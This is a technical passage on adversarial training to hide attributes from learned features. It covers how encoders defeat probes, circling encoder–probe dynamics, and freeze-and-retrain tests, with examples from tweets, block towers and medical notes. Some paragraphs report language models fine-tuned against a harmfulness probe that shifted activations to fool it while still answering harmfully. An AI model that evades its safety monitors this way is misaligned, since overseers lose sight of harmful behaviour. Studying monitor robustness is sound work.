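If the decoder is also at its best response and we measure losses in bits, the unrestricted objective is H(Y|Z) + |λ|·I(Z;S). When the task label Y is identical to the attribute S, this equals (1 − |λ|)·H(S|Z) plus a constant. The best encoder then keeps all information about S if |λ| is below 1 and removes all of it if |λ| is above 1.

In the 90% example there is no such threshold. The three-output encoder has H(Y|Z) = 0.8 bits, the lowest value possible for features independent of S. Suppose the encoder moves a further small share ε of the group with S = 1, all with Y = 1, from "unknown" to "Y is 1". This lowers the task loss by about ε/2 bits and adds only about 2ε² bits of information about S. For any λ, the change is worthwhile if ε is small enough.

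No finite λ therefore gives I(Z;S) = 0 in this example, even with a perfect probe, a perfect optimiser and unlimited data. A larger λ makes the leak smaller. With |λ| = 10, the best ε for this change is about 0.012, which leaks about 0.0003 bits. That would be harmless in most applications, but designers cannot always use a weight that large; Elazar and Goldberg's training, for example, became unstable above 5.

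### A guarantee against every adversary

Zhao and colleagues derive a guarantee that holds for every adversary with access to the features, including ones much stronger than the training probe. For an attribute with two values, let H be the conditional entropy H(S|Z) in bits. Any adversary's error rate is then at least

H / (2·log₂(6/H))

Anyone who knows the adversary's guess and whether it is wrong knows S. The uncertainty about S that remains given the features, H(S|Z), therefore cannot exceed the entropy of whether the guess is right or wrong, so the adversary must err often when H(S|Z) is large. This holds for any adversary that has no information about S beyond the features.

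The formula is simpler than the exact solution but gives a weaker bound. At H = 1 it guarantees an error of at least 19.3%, although the true minimum is 50%. At H = 0.5 it guarantees at least 7.0%, while solving the entropy equation exactly gives 11.0%.

A more serious limitation is that nobody knows H(S|Z) for a trained network. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues use the cross-entropy of the best adversary they found, which can only overestimate H(S|Z), so a weak adversary makes the guarantee look stronger than it is. For the features (K, S xor K), a logistic adversary has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, and the formula would give a minimum error of 19.3%, but a probe with one hidden layer makes no errors.

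Zhao and colleagues report that the bound held for every representation-learning method they tested on census records and photographs of faces. This is weak evidence that the adversary missed no information, because a well-calibrated adversary's error rate automatically satisfies a bound computed from its own cross-entropy.

They also prove that a low adversary advantage limits accuracy on the task. The advantage is the largest difference between the groups in how often an adversary guesses S = 1. When the advantage is zero in the 90% example, their theorem implies an average error of at least 13.3%, a much weaker bound than the 40% from Zhao and Gordon's argument.

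### A guarantee that training converges without leaking

In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) try to prove a result about the training process itself. Their encoder is BERT followed by a small network, the scrubber, whose output is the representation. They train it mainly to raise the entropy of the probe's predictions.

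Let E₀ be an encoder whose output contains no information about S, and f₀ the best probe for it, which ignores the features. Let E* and f* be the encoder and probe at the end of training, and let L(E, f) be the probe's loss. The proof chains four comparisons:

L(E*, f₀) ≥ L(E*, f*) ≥ L(E₀, f*) ≥ L(E₀, f₀) = L(E*, f₀)

- L(E*, f₀) ≥ L(E*, f*) because f* is the best probe for the final features.
- L(E*, f*) ≥ L(E₀, f*) because, by assumption, no other encoder would give f* a higher loss.
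- L(E₀, f*) ≥ L(E₀, f₀) because no probe can beat f₀ on features without information.
- L(E₀, f₀) = L(E*, f₀) because f₀ gives the same answer whatever the features are.

The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal, and the final probe does no better than guessing. If that probe is also strong enough to detect any information about S in the features, the features contain none.

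The proof depends mostly on the second comparison. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues derive it by assuming that training converges, but the encoder also has to lower the task loss, and gradient descent may stop at a local optimum. The table of encoder changes above also shows that if f* is a logistic probe with any non-zero weight, an encoder with unbounded outputs can always raise the probe's loss. The comparison can then hold only if f* already gives the features zero weight, which is nearly what the proof is meant to establish.

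Two of the other conditions are hard to meet together. The probe's loss must be convex in its weights, which is true of a single-layer probe like theirs but generally not of networks with hidden layers. The probe must also be able to predict the attribute as well as possible, and a single-layer probe cannot predict even an attribute encoded as a simple XOR.

The proof also assumes that training starts from features that contain no information about the attribute, whereas the experiments start from pre-trained BERT. A separate probe predicted race from BERT's original features with an F1 score of 74.3, where guessing gives 50 (F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds). After adversarial training, a new probe still scored 58.2 on the scrubber's output.

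## How features can defeat a probe and keep the attribute

An encoder with only two features can defeat a probe in several ways, and most of them keep the attribute. Let s be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the encoder output

z₁ = 2s + n₁ and z₂ = n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that answers with the sign of z₁ is wrong only when the noise exceeds 2 in the wrong direction, so it is right 97.7% of the time. The features contain 0.91 bits about s, out of a possible 1.

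The table shows how five changes to the encoder affect three probes. The fixed probe still outputs the sign of z₁. The retrained linear probe can have new weights and a new threshold, and the retrained quadratic probe can also use the squared features.

| Change to the encoder | Fixed probe | Best linear probe | Best quadratic probe | Present information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0.91 bits |
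| Move the signal to z₂ | 50.0% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0.91 bits |
| Flip the signal's sign | 2.3% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0.91 bits |
| Add 4 to z₁ | 51.1% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0.91 bits |
| Encode s only in the spread of z₁ | 50.0% | 62.1% | 74.2% | 0.27 bits |
| Cut the signal from 2s to 0.1s | 54.0% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 0.007 bits |

### Moving, shifting, spreading and shrinking the signal

The fixed probe gives z₂ no weight, so the encoder can store s there without penalty. A retrained probe puts its weight on z₂ and recovers all of s.

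Adding 4 to z₁ puts almost every example above the fixed probe's threshold of zero, so the probe nearly always outputs +1. A retrained probe only needs a threshold of 4.

A similar shift occurs in language models. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models to lower the score of a probe that detects harmful responses. The loss penalized activations on the harmful side of the probe's boundary, whether or not the response was harmful, so moving all activations by the same amount would satisfy it. When the probe was held fixed, the activations for harmful and harmless responses crossed the boundary together and stayed separable, and the models kept giving harmful answers.

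Continued training can also move a model's features far enough to defeat a probe. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes matched to a language model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift) restored their performance in all nine cases. Fitting the map required pairs of old and new activations but no labels. Rotation alone recovered about half of the drift. The first three changes in the table are all affine maps, so someone could undo them in the same way.

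When s is encoded in the spread, z₁ averages zero in both groups but has a standard deviation of 1 when s = −1 and 3 when s = +1. A linear probe can at best answer +1 above some threshold t, which gives it an accuracy of

½ [Φ(t) + 1 − Φ(t/3)]

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. The maximum is 62.1%, at t = 1.57. A quadratic probe can answer +1 whenever z₁ is more than 1.57 from zero in either direction, and reaches 74.2%. A logistic probe trained on cross-entropy does worse than both. Because the group averages are equal, its loss is lowest with all weights at zero, as in the xor example, and it can only guess. This change does destroy information, but a logistic probe cannot read any of the 0.27 bits that remain.

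Cutting the signal to 0.1s while leaving the noise at 1 removes nearly all the information about s. The sign of z₁ is still the best possible guess, so no probe can be right more than 54.0% of the time. If the encoder had shrunk the noise by the same factor, the change would be invertible and even the fixed probe would score 97.7%.

A retrained linear probe loses accuracy in both of the last two cases, so the drop alone does not show which case has occurred. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* also tested a loss that pulls a model's hidden state towards a reconstruction of that state. Retrained probes lost accuracy there too, and the paper concludes that the information is gone. That is the most natural explanation, but the loss could instead have left some information in a form that those probes cannot read.

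### Scores below chance

After the sign flip, the fixed probe is right 2.3% of the time, which is as strong a sign of leakage as 97.7% accuracy. Either score implies that the features contain at least 0.84 bits of information about s.

The encoder can push a probe this far below chance only by moving the two groups in opposite directions, so it has to compute s for each input, at least implicitly. It can add 4 to every z₁ without computing s, but that cannot bring the score below 50%.

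Fuchs and colleagues saw a sign of this in their block-tower network. The misleading cue they suppressed was whether any block would topple with nothing on top of it. As they raised the suppression weight to about 10, the network's answers correlated less with this cue, but at higher weights the correlation rose again. They explain that the network had to extract the cue to push the probe's accuracy below 50%. Their encoder was trained on flipped labels, which directly rewards it for making the probe confidently wrong.

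With more than two labels, a below-chance score can imply much less information. If there are five equally frequent labels and the probe is never right, each answer rules out one label, so the features carry at least 0.32 bits about the attribute. With 1,000 equally frequent identities, the minimum is about 0.001 bits.

Features that defeat a probe may still contain enough information to identify every person. Suppose an encoder makes a fixed probe mistake each person for one particular other person, and no two people are mistaken for the same one. The probe is always wrong, but anyone who knows which person is mistaken for which can recover every identity from its answers. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* shows identities being remapped in a data set of celebrity photographs, including cases where one person is remapped to several others. Remapping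 removes information about identity only if it makes different people harder to tell apart.

### The chase between encoder and probe

A probe that keeps training will eventually correct for a flipped sign, but the encoder can then flip it back. To see how this plays out, let the encoder choose the size a of the signal in z₁ = a·s + n₁, and let the probe choose a weight w, so that its score is w·z₁. The probe's reward is the average of s times its score. The noise averages out, so this reward is

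w·a

Training adjusts the probe to raise w·a and the encoder to lower it. The only point at which neither can improve is where a and w are both zero, which would mean the attribute is gone from the representation.

Gradient training circles that point without reaching it. With very small steps, w increases at a rate of a, while a decreases at a rate of w. The rate of change of a² + w² is then −2aw + 2wa = 0, so (a, w) stays at a constant distance from the solution. The table shows one lap starting at a = 2 and w = 0.

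| Part of the lap completed | Signal a | Weight w | Adversarial probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 3/8 | −1.41 | 1.41 | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| 5/8 | −1.41 | −1.41 | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 3/4 | 0 | −2 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 7/8 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 7.9% | 92.1% |

A quarter of the way through the cycle, the signal really is zero. But the probe's weight is then at its largest, and its gradient pushes the signal past zero to the opposite sign. Over a full cycle, the adversarial probe averages 50% accuracy. If the encoder were frozen at a random moment and the probe retrained, its accuracy would average about 86%.

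With two features, the adversarial probe can be at chance throughout. Let the encoder put a signal of strength a₁ in z₁ and a₂ in z₂, and let the probe have weights w₁ and w₂. The reward becomes w₁a₁ + w₂a₂. If training starts with a = (2, 0) and w = (0, 2), then at time t

a = (2 cos t, −2 sin t) and w = (2 sin t, 2 cos t)

The signal keeps its full strength as it rotates through the two features. The probe's weights rotate with it but stay at a right angle to it, so the reward is always zero and the probe's accuracy is always exactly 50%. If the encoder were frozen at any point, a retrained probe would be 97.7% accurate.

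Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, proved that the same circling occurs in a generative adversarial network whose generator and discriminator have one weight each. They also showed that, with steps of finite size, updating both sides simultaneously increases the distance from the solution at every step, whatever the learning rate. In the one-feature game with a learning rate of 0.1, a lap takes 63 steps and the distance grows by 37% per lap. If the two sides take turns, they circle the solution without approaching it. Letting the discriminator learn faster did not help, because in their example it has no best weight unless the generator is already at the solution. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) proves that training on this example also goes in circles under a newer loss.

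In practice, cross-entropy also penalises confident errors, which the reward w·a leaves out. When the signal is weak, a large weight on a noisy feature makes the probe confidently wrong about half the time. The penalty then pulls w back towards zero, which damps the circling. Mescheder and colleagues proved that Gaussian noise has this effect in their example, and that penalising the discriminator's gradient also makes training converge near the solution.

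How much the noise helps depends on its size relative to the learning rate. For the one-feature encoder and a logistic probe, very small steps near the solution reduce the distance to it by about 80% per lap if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but by only 1.6% if the standard deviation is 0.1. Simultaneous updates converge only if the learning rate is smaller than the noise variance, which is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The encoder in the opening example would therefore probably settle close to a = 0, and lasting cycles are more likely when an attribute stands out clearly from the noise.

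Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, explain in general terms why adversarial training can fail to converge. Near a solution, a matrix describes how the two sides' weights move. The real parts of its eigenvalues determine the pull towards the solution, and the imaginary parts determine the rotation around it. When the pull is weak compared with the rotation, training converges only if the steps are tiny. In a generative adversarial network they trained on eight clusters of points, most eigenvalues near the solution had real parts close to zero.

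Circling is harder to observe directly in large encoders, but several results fit it. Fuchs and colleagues' probe recovered fully once they froze the block-tower network, and they attribute its earlier failure to constant shifting of the representation. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's predictions gradually lost their correlation with the attribute, yet a logistic regression trained afterwards recovered much of it. When *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* updated its probes throughout training, their directions rotated by up to about 90°. This shows that the probes were following a changing representation, but the models' behaviour also improved, so the change was not just evasion.

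### Rewarding error or uncertainty

The signal overshoots zero because the encoder is rewarded for the probe's error. In the noiseless one-feature game with a logistic probe, this reward pushes a with a force of −w/2 near the solution, even when a is already zero. If the encoder is instead rewarded for the entropy of the probe's prediction, the force is −a·w²/4. This force always points towards a = 0 and vanishes there, so with small steps the signal does not cross zero.

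Roy and Boddeti found this difference in their three-weight model. With the main task's weight held at zero, the encoder and probe circled when the encoder was trained to maximize the probe's error, and converged when it was trained to maximize the entropy of the probe's predictions. Both versions converged when the probe received the square of the feature, perhaps because flipping a feature's sign does not change its square.

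They also give an example with three labels, of which the first is correct. One probe assigns them probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5, and another assigns 0.33 to each. Both have the same cross-entropy, because it depends only on the correct label's probability. But the first prediction has an entropy of 1.01 nats, while the second has 1.10, the maximum for three labels. Training the encoder to maximize entropy therefore favors the second prediction, while training it to maximize cross-entropy favors neither. Only the cross-entropy objective needs attribute labels to update the encoder.

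*Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem when a network learns features for two data sets at once. If both sets of features can change, the discriminator can "simply flip the sign of its prediction" whenever the encoder reaches its optimum, and training oscillates. One remedy the paper discusses, the domain confusion loss, trains the encoder to bring the discriminator's prediction close to 50% for each data set. The paper's own method uses flipped labels instead, because it keeps one data set's features fixed.

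The confusion loss and the entropy reward have the same optimum but give the encoder gradients of different sizes. When a shift has made a logistic probe 99.9% confident in one answer, the slope of the entropy with respect to the probe's score is only 0.007, compared with 0.499 for the confusion loss. The entropy reward therefore gives the encoder only a weak gradient for undoing the shift.

A third option is to apply a penalty whenever the probe does better or worse than guessing. Feutry, Piantanida and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Anonymized Representations with Adversarial Neural Networks*, first tried an objective similar to Ganin and Lempitsky's, but training was unstable. They point out that confident wrong answers can raise cross-entropy without limit, which can produce very large gradients, and that the probe doesn't need to do worse than random guessing. Their penalty is the absolute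 difference between the probe's loss on the true labels and its loss on labels drawn independently of the features.

For a logistic probe, this penalty equals the absolute covariance of the probe's score t and the label y, where y is 1 when s = +1 and 0 when s = −1. The loss on one example is log(1 + e^t) − y·t, and the first term cancels in the difference because it does not depend on the label.

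The best logistic probe for the original two features has the score t = 4z₁ and gives a penalty of 4. With that probe fixed, flipping the sign of z₁ or adding 4 to it leaves the penalty at 4, so neither change helps the encoder. Cutting the signal to 0.1s lowers the penalty to 0.2. Moving the signal to z₂ or encoding it in the spread lowers the penalty to zero, although the attribute is still there. If the probe keeps training, it can find the signal in z₂. No linear score can detect a signal in the spread through this penalty, because the group averages are equal.

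The entropy target has a similar gap, and in Roy and Boddeti's own tests it reduced leakage but did not end it. They trained encoders on points from four Gaussian clusters, froze them, and trained a logistic classifier to predict each point's colour, the suppressed attribute. The classifier was right 70% of the time with encoders trained for error and 63% with encoders trained for entropy. On photographs of faces lit from five directions, a new probe identified the direction with 57% accuracy after training for error and 40% after training for entropy. Accuracy at recognising the person was 89% in both cases. If the five directions are equally common, guessing would be right 20% of the time.

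## Freezing the network and retraining a probe

Roy and Boddeti treat the probe inside the training loop as a proxy for an unknown adversary who will later use their own classifier. They also tested their frozen encoders with new classifiers. In a freeze test like this, the experimenter takes the adversary's role.

### The procedure and its reference points

1. Stop adversarial training and freeze the encoder.
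2. Run labelled examples through the encoder and store the features with their attribute labels. From here on, the probe needs neither the encoder nor the original inputs.
3. Train a probe on one part of the stored features.
4. Score the probe on the other part, which it has not seen.

Many networks use dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training, or batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using the average and spread of the current batch. Both make the features of a given input vary from one pass to the next even when the weights are frozen, so the experimenter also has to turn dropout off and hold the rescaling constant.

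Step 4 needs examples the probe hasn't seen because a large probe can memorise its training labels. It also helps if the examples are new to the encoder, which may have hidden the attribute better on its own training data. In Elazar and Goldberg's test, the retrained probe scored 59.7% on tweets the encoder had never processed, compared with 56.0% in the original test.

The retrained probe's score needs four others beside it:

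- **Guessing.** A score reliably above this level shows that the features contain some information about the attribute.
- **The adversarial probe's last score.** The gap between this and the retrained probe's score is the amount by which the training-time score understated the leak.
- **A probe on a network trained without the adversary.** This is the leak that suppression was supposed to remove. The comparison is fair only if both probes have the same design, data and training time.
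- **A network trained directly on the attribute.** If even this network can only guess, the inputs may not reveal the attribute at all, and a low score from the retrained probe says nothing about suppression.

For race in the tweets, these four scores were 50%, 49.0%, 64.5% and 83.9%. The retrained probe scored 56.0%, well above the level expected from training but below the leak from an ordinary network.

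Direct training is only a benchmark, although Elazar and Goldberg call it an upper bound. When they probed DeepMoji, an encoder that other researchers had trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis, they recovered race with 84.7% accuracy, slightly more than their own network achieved when they trained it on race directly.

### Block towers that look unstable

A tower of blocks stands only if, at every joint, the centre of mass of everything above lies over the area of contact. Fuchs and colleagues call such a tower globally stable. They call a tower locally stable if each block would balance on the one below it with nothing on top. A tower can have either property without the other. A block that sticks out too far to balance alone may stay up because the blocks above counterbalance it. A tower whose blocks would each balance alone may still fall because it leans a little more at each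 level.

Fuchs and colleagues simulated 1,000 towers for each of the four combinations, with random colours, textures and lighting. They rendered every tower from 16 camera angles, which gave 64,000 images. They used 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The main task was to predict global stability from an image. They called a tower easy if its local and global labels agreed and hard if they disagreed.

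The image classifier was Inception-v4, which had the best results on this task at the time. The table shows its accuracy on each kind of tower after training on all towers, only easy ones, or only hard ones.

| Locally | Globally | Kind | Trained on all | Trained on easy | Trained on hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | Easy | 99% | 98% | 35% |
| Unstable | Unstable | Easy | 97% | 97% | 66% |
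| Stable | Unstable | Hard | 94% | 65% | 67% |
| Unstable | Stable | Hard | 94% | 68% | 34% |
| Average | | | 96% | 82% | 51% |

Global stability depends only on the physics of the whole tower, so a network that had learned it would do equally well on all four kinds of tower. After training on easy towers, the network made about 13 times as many errors on hard ones, which suggests that it was using local stability as a shortcut. After training on hard towers, it predicted "unstable" about two thirds of the time regardless of the tower, so it had learned almost nothing. In that case, a helpful probe (positive λ) that learned to predict the joint where the tower gives way raised accuracy from 51% to 90%.

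To break the shortcut, Fuchs and colleagues returned to training the network on easy towers and added an adversarial probe for local stability. The probe had two layers and read the last layer before the network's output, so the decoder was little more than a final linear step. The probe received labels for all four kinds of tower. On easy towers alone, the local and global labels coincide, so an encoder that hid local stability would also have hidden the global stability that the decoder had to predict. Over equal numbers of all four kinds, the two labels are independent, and Zhao and Gordon's bound allows the encoder to hide one without losing accuracy on the other.

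Accuracy on the hard towers rose from 66% to 88%, while accuracy on the easy ones stayed high. The gain grew with the suppression weight up to about 10, above which performance on the main task got worse.

The probe's labels gave the network new information about hard towers, which could have produced the gain without any suppression. To test this, Fuchs and colleagues used the same labels with a positive λ. This made the network worse on hard towers, so access to the labels is not enough to produce the gain.

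This control doesn't rule out that some of the rise to 88% came from indirect training on hard towers, where local and global stability have opposite answers. The adversarial loss pushes the encoder towards features that the probe misreads, and a decoder that relies on local stability reads the features much as the probe does. On hard towers, the loss therefore also pushes the decoder towards the correct answer about global stability. On easy towers, it pushes the decoder towards the wrong answer, but the decoder is also trained on labels for those towers, which counteract the push.

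### The probe after epoch 120

In an appendix to *Neural Stethoscopes*, the preprint of the same work, Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2018) ask whether the network had discarded information about local stability or only made it harder to read. They trained adversarially for 120 epochs (passes through the data), then froze the main network and kept training the probe. The probe's accuracy on local stability returned to the baseline, the level a probe reached on a network trained without an adversary.

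Fuchs and colleagues conclude that the probe had failed to read the information because the representation kept shifting, not because the information had been removed. They add that the better results on hard towers mean local stability had also become harder for the decoder to read, so the training had served its purpose even though it never settled.

The appendix describes one experiment, on one network and one attribute. It doesn't mention reinitializing the probe, so the probe apparently started from the weights it had at the end of adversarial training. This is a minor concern, because a probe that predicts the attribute on unseen images shows that the features contain information about it, whatever weights the probe started from.

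Continued training even has an advantage here, because if the probe kept its weights, data and training method, the only change at epoch 120 was that the encoder stopped updating. The encoder's updates must then have limited the probe's accuracy, as the shifting explanation predicts. The claim about the decoder has weaker support because it rests on accuracy on hard towers, not on the freeze test.

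### From a successful probe to information in the features

The inference from the test has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The features that the encoder produces for a given input no longer change.
2. A probe now predicts the attribute from these features, on unseen data, better than guessing.
3. Therefore the attribute was present in the features when the adversarial probe failed on them.

The adversarial probe and the retrained probe can be compared only if both are scored on the same features. The accuracy reported for a training epoch may be an average over thousands of slightly different encoders, because the encoder changes with each update. It is safer to score the adversarial probe again, with its final weights, on the frozen features before training a new probe.

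If guessing is right half the time, a guesser's accuracy on n independent examples varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 50/√n percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a probe whose true accuracy is 51%, at the usual 5% false-positive rate, a test needs about 15,000 independent examples. Several images of the same tower, or several tweets by the same person, count for less than the same number of independent examples. A probe may also succeed by recognising the towers or people it was trained on, so the test data should not include them.

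A new probe's success or failure is hard to interpret unless the encoder is frozen. An encoder that is still training might pick the attribute up again, because an untrained probe puts almost no pressure on it, and the probe would then succeed even if the attribute had been removed earlier. The probe might also fail only because the encoder kept changing in ways that stopped it from reading the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg tried resetting their adversarial probe every few epochs during training, and also tried letting it learn for a few epochs before its gradient reached the encoder. Neither change reduced the leak further than their other methods did.

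The conclusion applies only to the encoder as it was when frozen. In the one-feature game of the previous section, the signal passes through zero twice per lap, and an encoder frozen at either point would contain no information for any probe to read. Testing several checkpoints guards against drawing a conclusion from an unusual moment in training.

A successful probe is much stronger evidence than an unsuccessful one. Elazar and Goldberg call an attribute leaked if they can train a classifier to predict it better than chance, and guarded if they cannot. Any classifier that succeeds is enough to establish a leak. Their appendix proves that decisions based on guarded features are equally favourable to both groups, but the proof assumes that the features and the attribute are statistically independent. No number of failed classifiers can establish independence, as the cipher example showed.

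| Result on unseen data | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Full recovery: the probe does as well as on a network trained without the adversary | The attribute is present, and this probe family predicts it as accurately as if nobody had suppressed it | Whether the decoder still uses it |
| Partial recovery: the probe beats guessing but stays below that level | The attribute is present, but this family predicts it less accurately than before | Whether the encoder removed the rest or recoded it |
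| No recovery: the probe does no better than guessing | This family cannot read a detectable amount from this many examples | Whether another probe, or more examples, would succeed |

How much information a probe appears to recover depends on the scale. In the tweets, adversarial training cut the probe's accuracy above chance from 14.5 percentage points to 6, a 59% reduction. The minimum information about race that these accuracies imply fell by 83%, from 0.062 to 0.010 bits. Both percentages reflect only what the probe read, so neither is the share of race information that the encoder removed.

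### Continuing the old probe or starting a new one

Continuing to train the old probe helps explain a recovery, but a failure can be misleading. Take the encoder from the previous section, whose first feature z₁ is 2s plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the probe has a layer of hidden units of the form max(0, z₁ + b), where every b is at most 1, and the encoder subtracts 10 from z₁. The values now cluster around −8 and −12, so every hidden unit outputs zero for every example.

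The probe then produces the same output for every input. Because its hidden units are all at zero, their weights receive no gradient, and only the constant term in its output can still learn. The encoder receives no gradient from the probe either, so nothing moves it away from this position. The probe would stay at 50% accuracy however long training continued, and the experimenter might report that the attribute was gone. A new probe with random weights, some of them negative, would have active units and could reach 97.7%.

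A low learning rate can have a similar effect. Fuchs and colleagues reduced theirs by 2.5% after every epoch, a schedule that leaves about 5% of the starting rate by epoch 120. Their probe recovered anyway, but if it hadn't, the failure would have been weak evidence that the information was gone unless they had also trained a new probe from scratch. The best practice is to do both, retraining the old probe to test whether it failed because the encoder kept changing, and training several new ones to test whether the attribute can still be read.

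### Same design or a stronger one

When a retrained probe of the same design succeeds, as in Elazar and Goldberg's test, the adversarial probe had enough capacity. It must have failed because its training got stuck or because it adapted too slowly while the encoder kept changing.

*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* lists limited adversary capacity as one reason information can survive adversarial training. That is true in general but doesn't fit the paper's own test very well, because the probe that recovered the information was a logistic regression, and any adversary able to represent a linear classifier had at least that much capacity.

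If training converges and leaves the adversarial probe at its best possible weights, a retrained probe of the same design gains nothing on the same data. A large gap between the two probes' scores therefore suggests that training has not converged, and Fuchs and colleagues expect more stable training to improve adversarial probing. In *The Numerics of GANs*, Mescheder and colleagues propose one way to stabilise training, consensus optimisation, which penalises both sides by γ/2 times the squared length of their combined gradient.

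In the one-feature game, the probe's weight w has gradient a and the signal a has gradient −w, so the penalty is γ(a² + w²)/2. With γ = 0.1, the distance to the solution shrinks by about 47% per lap instead of staying constant. Mescheder and colleagues found that the method stabilised training for generators of images and of simple point clusters, but they did not test it on probes for attributes.

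Training against an adversary, even one that has converged, removes only what models of the adversary's design can read, so the test also needs stronger probes. If a probe of the same design fails and a larger one succeeds, the encoder has probably recoded the attribute in a form the smaller one cannot read. Song and Shmatikov added a step called de-censoring to their attack, which substantially raised its accuracy on adversarially trained features. By the data-processing inequality, transforming the features cannot add information about the attribute, so the gain came from reading more of what was already there. De-censoring helped less against a training method that also penalises how much the features retain about the input as a whole.

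Comparisons between layers need the opposite precaution, because a wider layer gives the probe more inputs and therefore more weights. To measure how easily probes could read stability at different depths of Inception-v4, Fuchs and colleagues connected each probe to its layer through a fixed number of links, spread evenly so that every unit had at least one. Local stability was easiest to read some way before the output, while global stability became steadily easier to read up to the end.

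### How many examples the probe gets

The amount of training data can matter as much as the probe's design. Suppose an encoder outputs 300 features, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the two groups' averages lie one unit apart in some direction. The best possible probe is right 69% of the time. A simple probe weights each feature by the difference between the group averages in its training data. It must estimate 300 weights, most of which may reflect only noise. With 100 labelled examples it is right about 56% of the time, with 1,000 about 63%, and with 10,000 about 68%.

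The frozen features are identical in all these cases, but an experimenter with 100 labels and a small test set could easily report no recovery, while one with 10,000 labels would report a serious leak. For a privacy claim, the probe should have at least as many labelled examples as an outsider could plausibly collect. It is also useful to plot the probe's accuracy against the number of examples. If the curve is still rising at the end, the final score understates what this kind of probe could read.

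### Medical notes and a probe that did not recover

*Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records* (Friedrich, Köhn and colleagues, 2019) made the freeze test a rule. Before hospitals can share patient notes, someone has to remove names, dates and other identifying details. Software could help, but training it requires notes that hospitals are not allowed to share. Friedrich and colleagues proposed that hospitals instead share a representation of the notes from which nobody could recover the identifying details.

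Friedrich and colleagues trained their encoder, which adds a learned amount of random noise to its inputs and outputs, against two adversaries. One predicts whether a representation and a sequence of word vectors come from the same sentence, and the other predicts whether two representations do. To create false pairs, they replaced one identifying word with one of its N nearest neighbours among the word vectors, so the adversaries succeed only if the representation reveals which of several similar words the note contained.

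One paper required the adversary to keep training on the frozen representation after the rest of the system had finished. According to the paper, there is evidence that the information "really is not contained in the representation anymore" only if the adversary still fails.

The adversary and the rest of the network were first trained together with a gradient reversal layer. After 20 more epochs on the frozen representation, the adversary could tell true pairs from false ones with over 80% accuracy on test data, compared with 50% for guessing.

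They then switched to a procedure by Feutry and colleagues. It first trains the encoder and the main task's network, then freezes the encoder while the adversary learns. After that, it alternates between one epoch of training the adversary and the main task's network with the encoder frozen, and one epoch of training only the encoder. The encoder's loss includes the penalty from the previous section for an adversary that does better or worse than guessing. With N up to 500, the adversary remained at chance after 50 more epochs on the frozen representation, even on its own training data. With N = 1,000, training never became stable, and the adversary always succeeded.

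Protection only slightly reduced performance on the main task. At N = 100, the software that looks for identifying details had an F1 score of 97.40% with the protected representation and 97.67% without protection.

The adversary's failure up to N = 500 is better evidence of removal than most failures of this kind. The encoder's noise may have destroyed the information, and the adversary's design could find a leak, since it did so after joint training and again at N = 1,000. But Friedrich and colleagues describe further training of the same adversary rather than a new one, so it could have been stuck like the probe whose hidden units had all gone to zero. They also tested only whether an adversary can match pairs that differ in a single word. A hospital would still want to know whether a different adversary, trained to predict a patient's name or home town directly, would also fail.

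## What retrained probes recovered from text, faces and records

Friedrich and colleagues' adversary stayed at chance on frozen features, but few others have. On tweets, photographs, voices and sensor recordings, a retrained probe has usually scored well above chance and somewhat below a probe on a network trained without an adversary. How much it recovers varies greatly between attributes.

### Race, gender and age in tweets

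Besides predicting mood while hiding race, Elazar and Goldberg tried three other combinations. In these, they deleted mentions of other users from the tweets and trained the network to predict which tweets had contained one, while the adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age group, depending on the combination. The gender and age labels came from an existing collection of tweets by 436 users, which annotators had labeled with the help of LinkedIn profiles. Each label applied to half of the tweets, so guessing scored 50%.

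The encoder was a one-layer LSTM, a common design for text before transformers, so the exact scores are now mostly of historical interest. The adversary and the attacker (Elazar and Goldberg's name for a retrained probe) each had one hidden layer of 300 units.

The adversary's accuracy ended at or near 50% in all four cases. The attacker scored 56.0% for race on the mood network's features (64.5% without an adversary), 63.1% for race on the mention network's (71.5%), 58.5% for gender (60.1%) and 57.3% for age (59.4%). Adversarial training lowered main-task accuracy by two to three percentage points, except in the mention network trained to hide race, where accuracy did not fall.

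Adversarial training cut the attacker's margin over guessing by 59% for race in the mood network, but by only 39% for race in the mention network, 22% for age and 16% for gender. Even the 16% cut is uncertain, because it is a difference of 1.6 percentage points on about 10,000 tweets by at most 436 people, and tweets by the same person are not independent examples. The adversary's score was much the same in all four cases, so an engineer who watched only that score would have missed these differences.

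Elazar and Goldberg also report the gap between the attacker's score and the adversary's. For race in the mood network they give 5.0 points, although 56.0 − 49.0 is 7.0. That figure makes sense if they measured how far each score lies from 50%, in either direction, and subtracted 1.0 from 6.0. If so, their gap of 9.2 points for race in the mention network means that adversary scored 3.9 points from 50%, not quite at chance.

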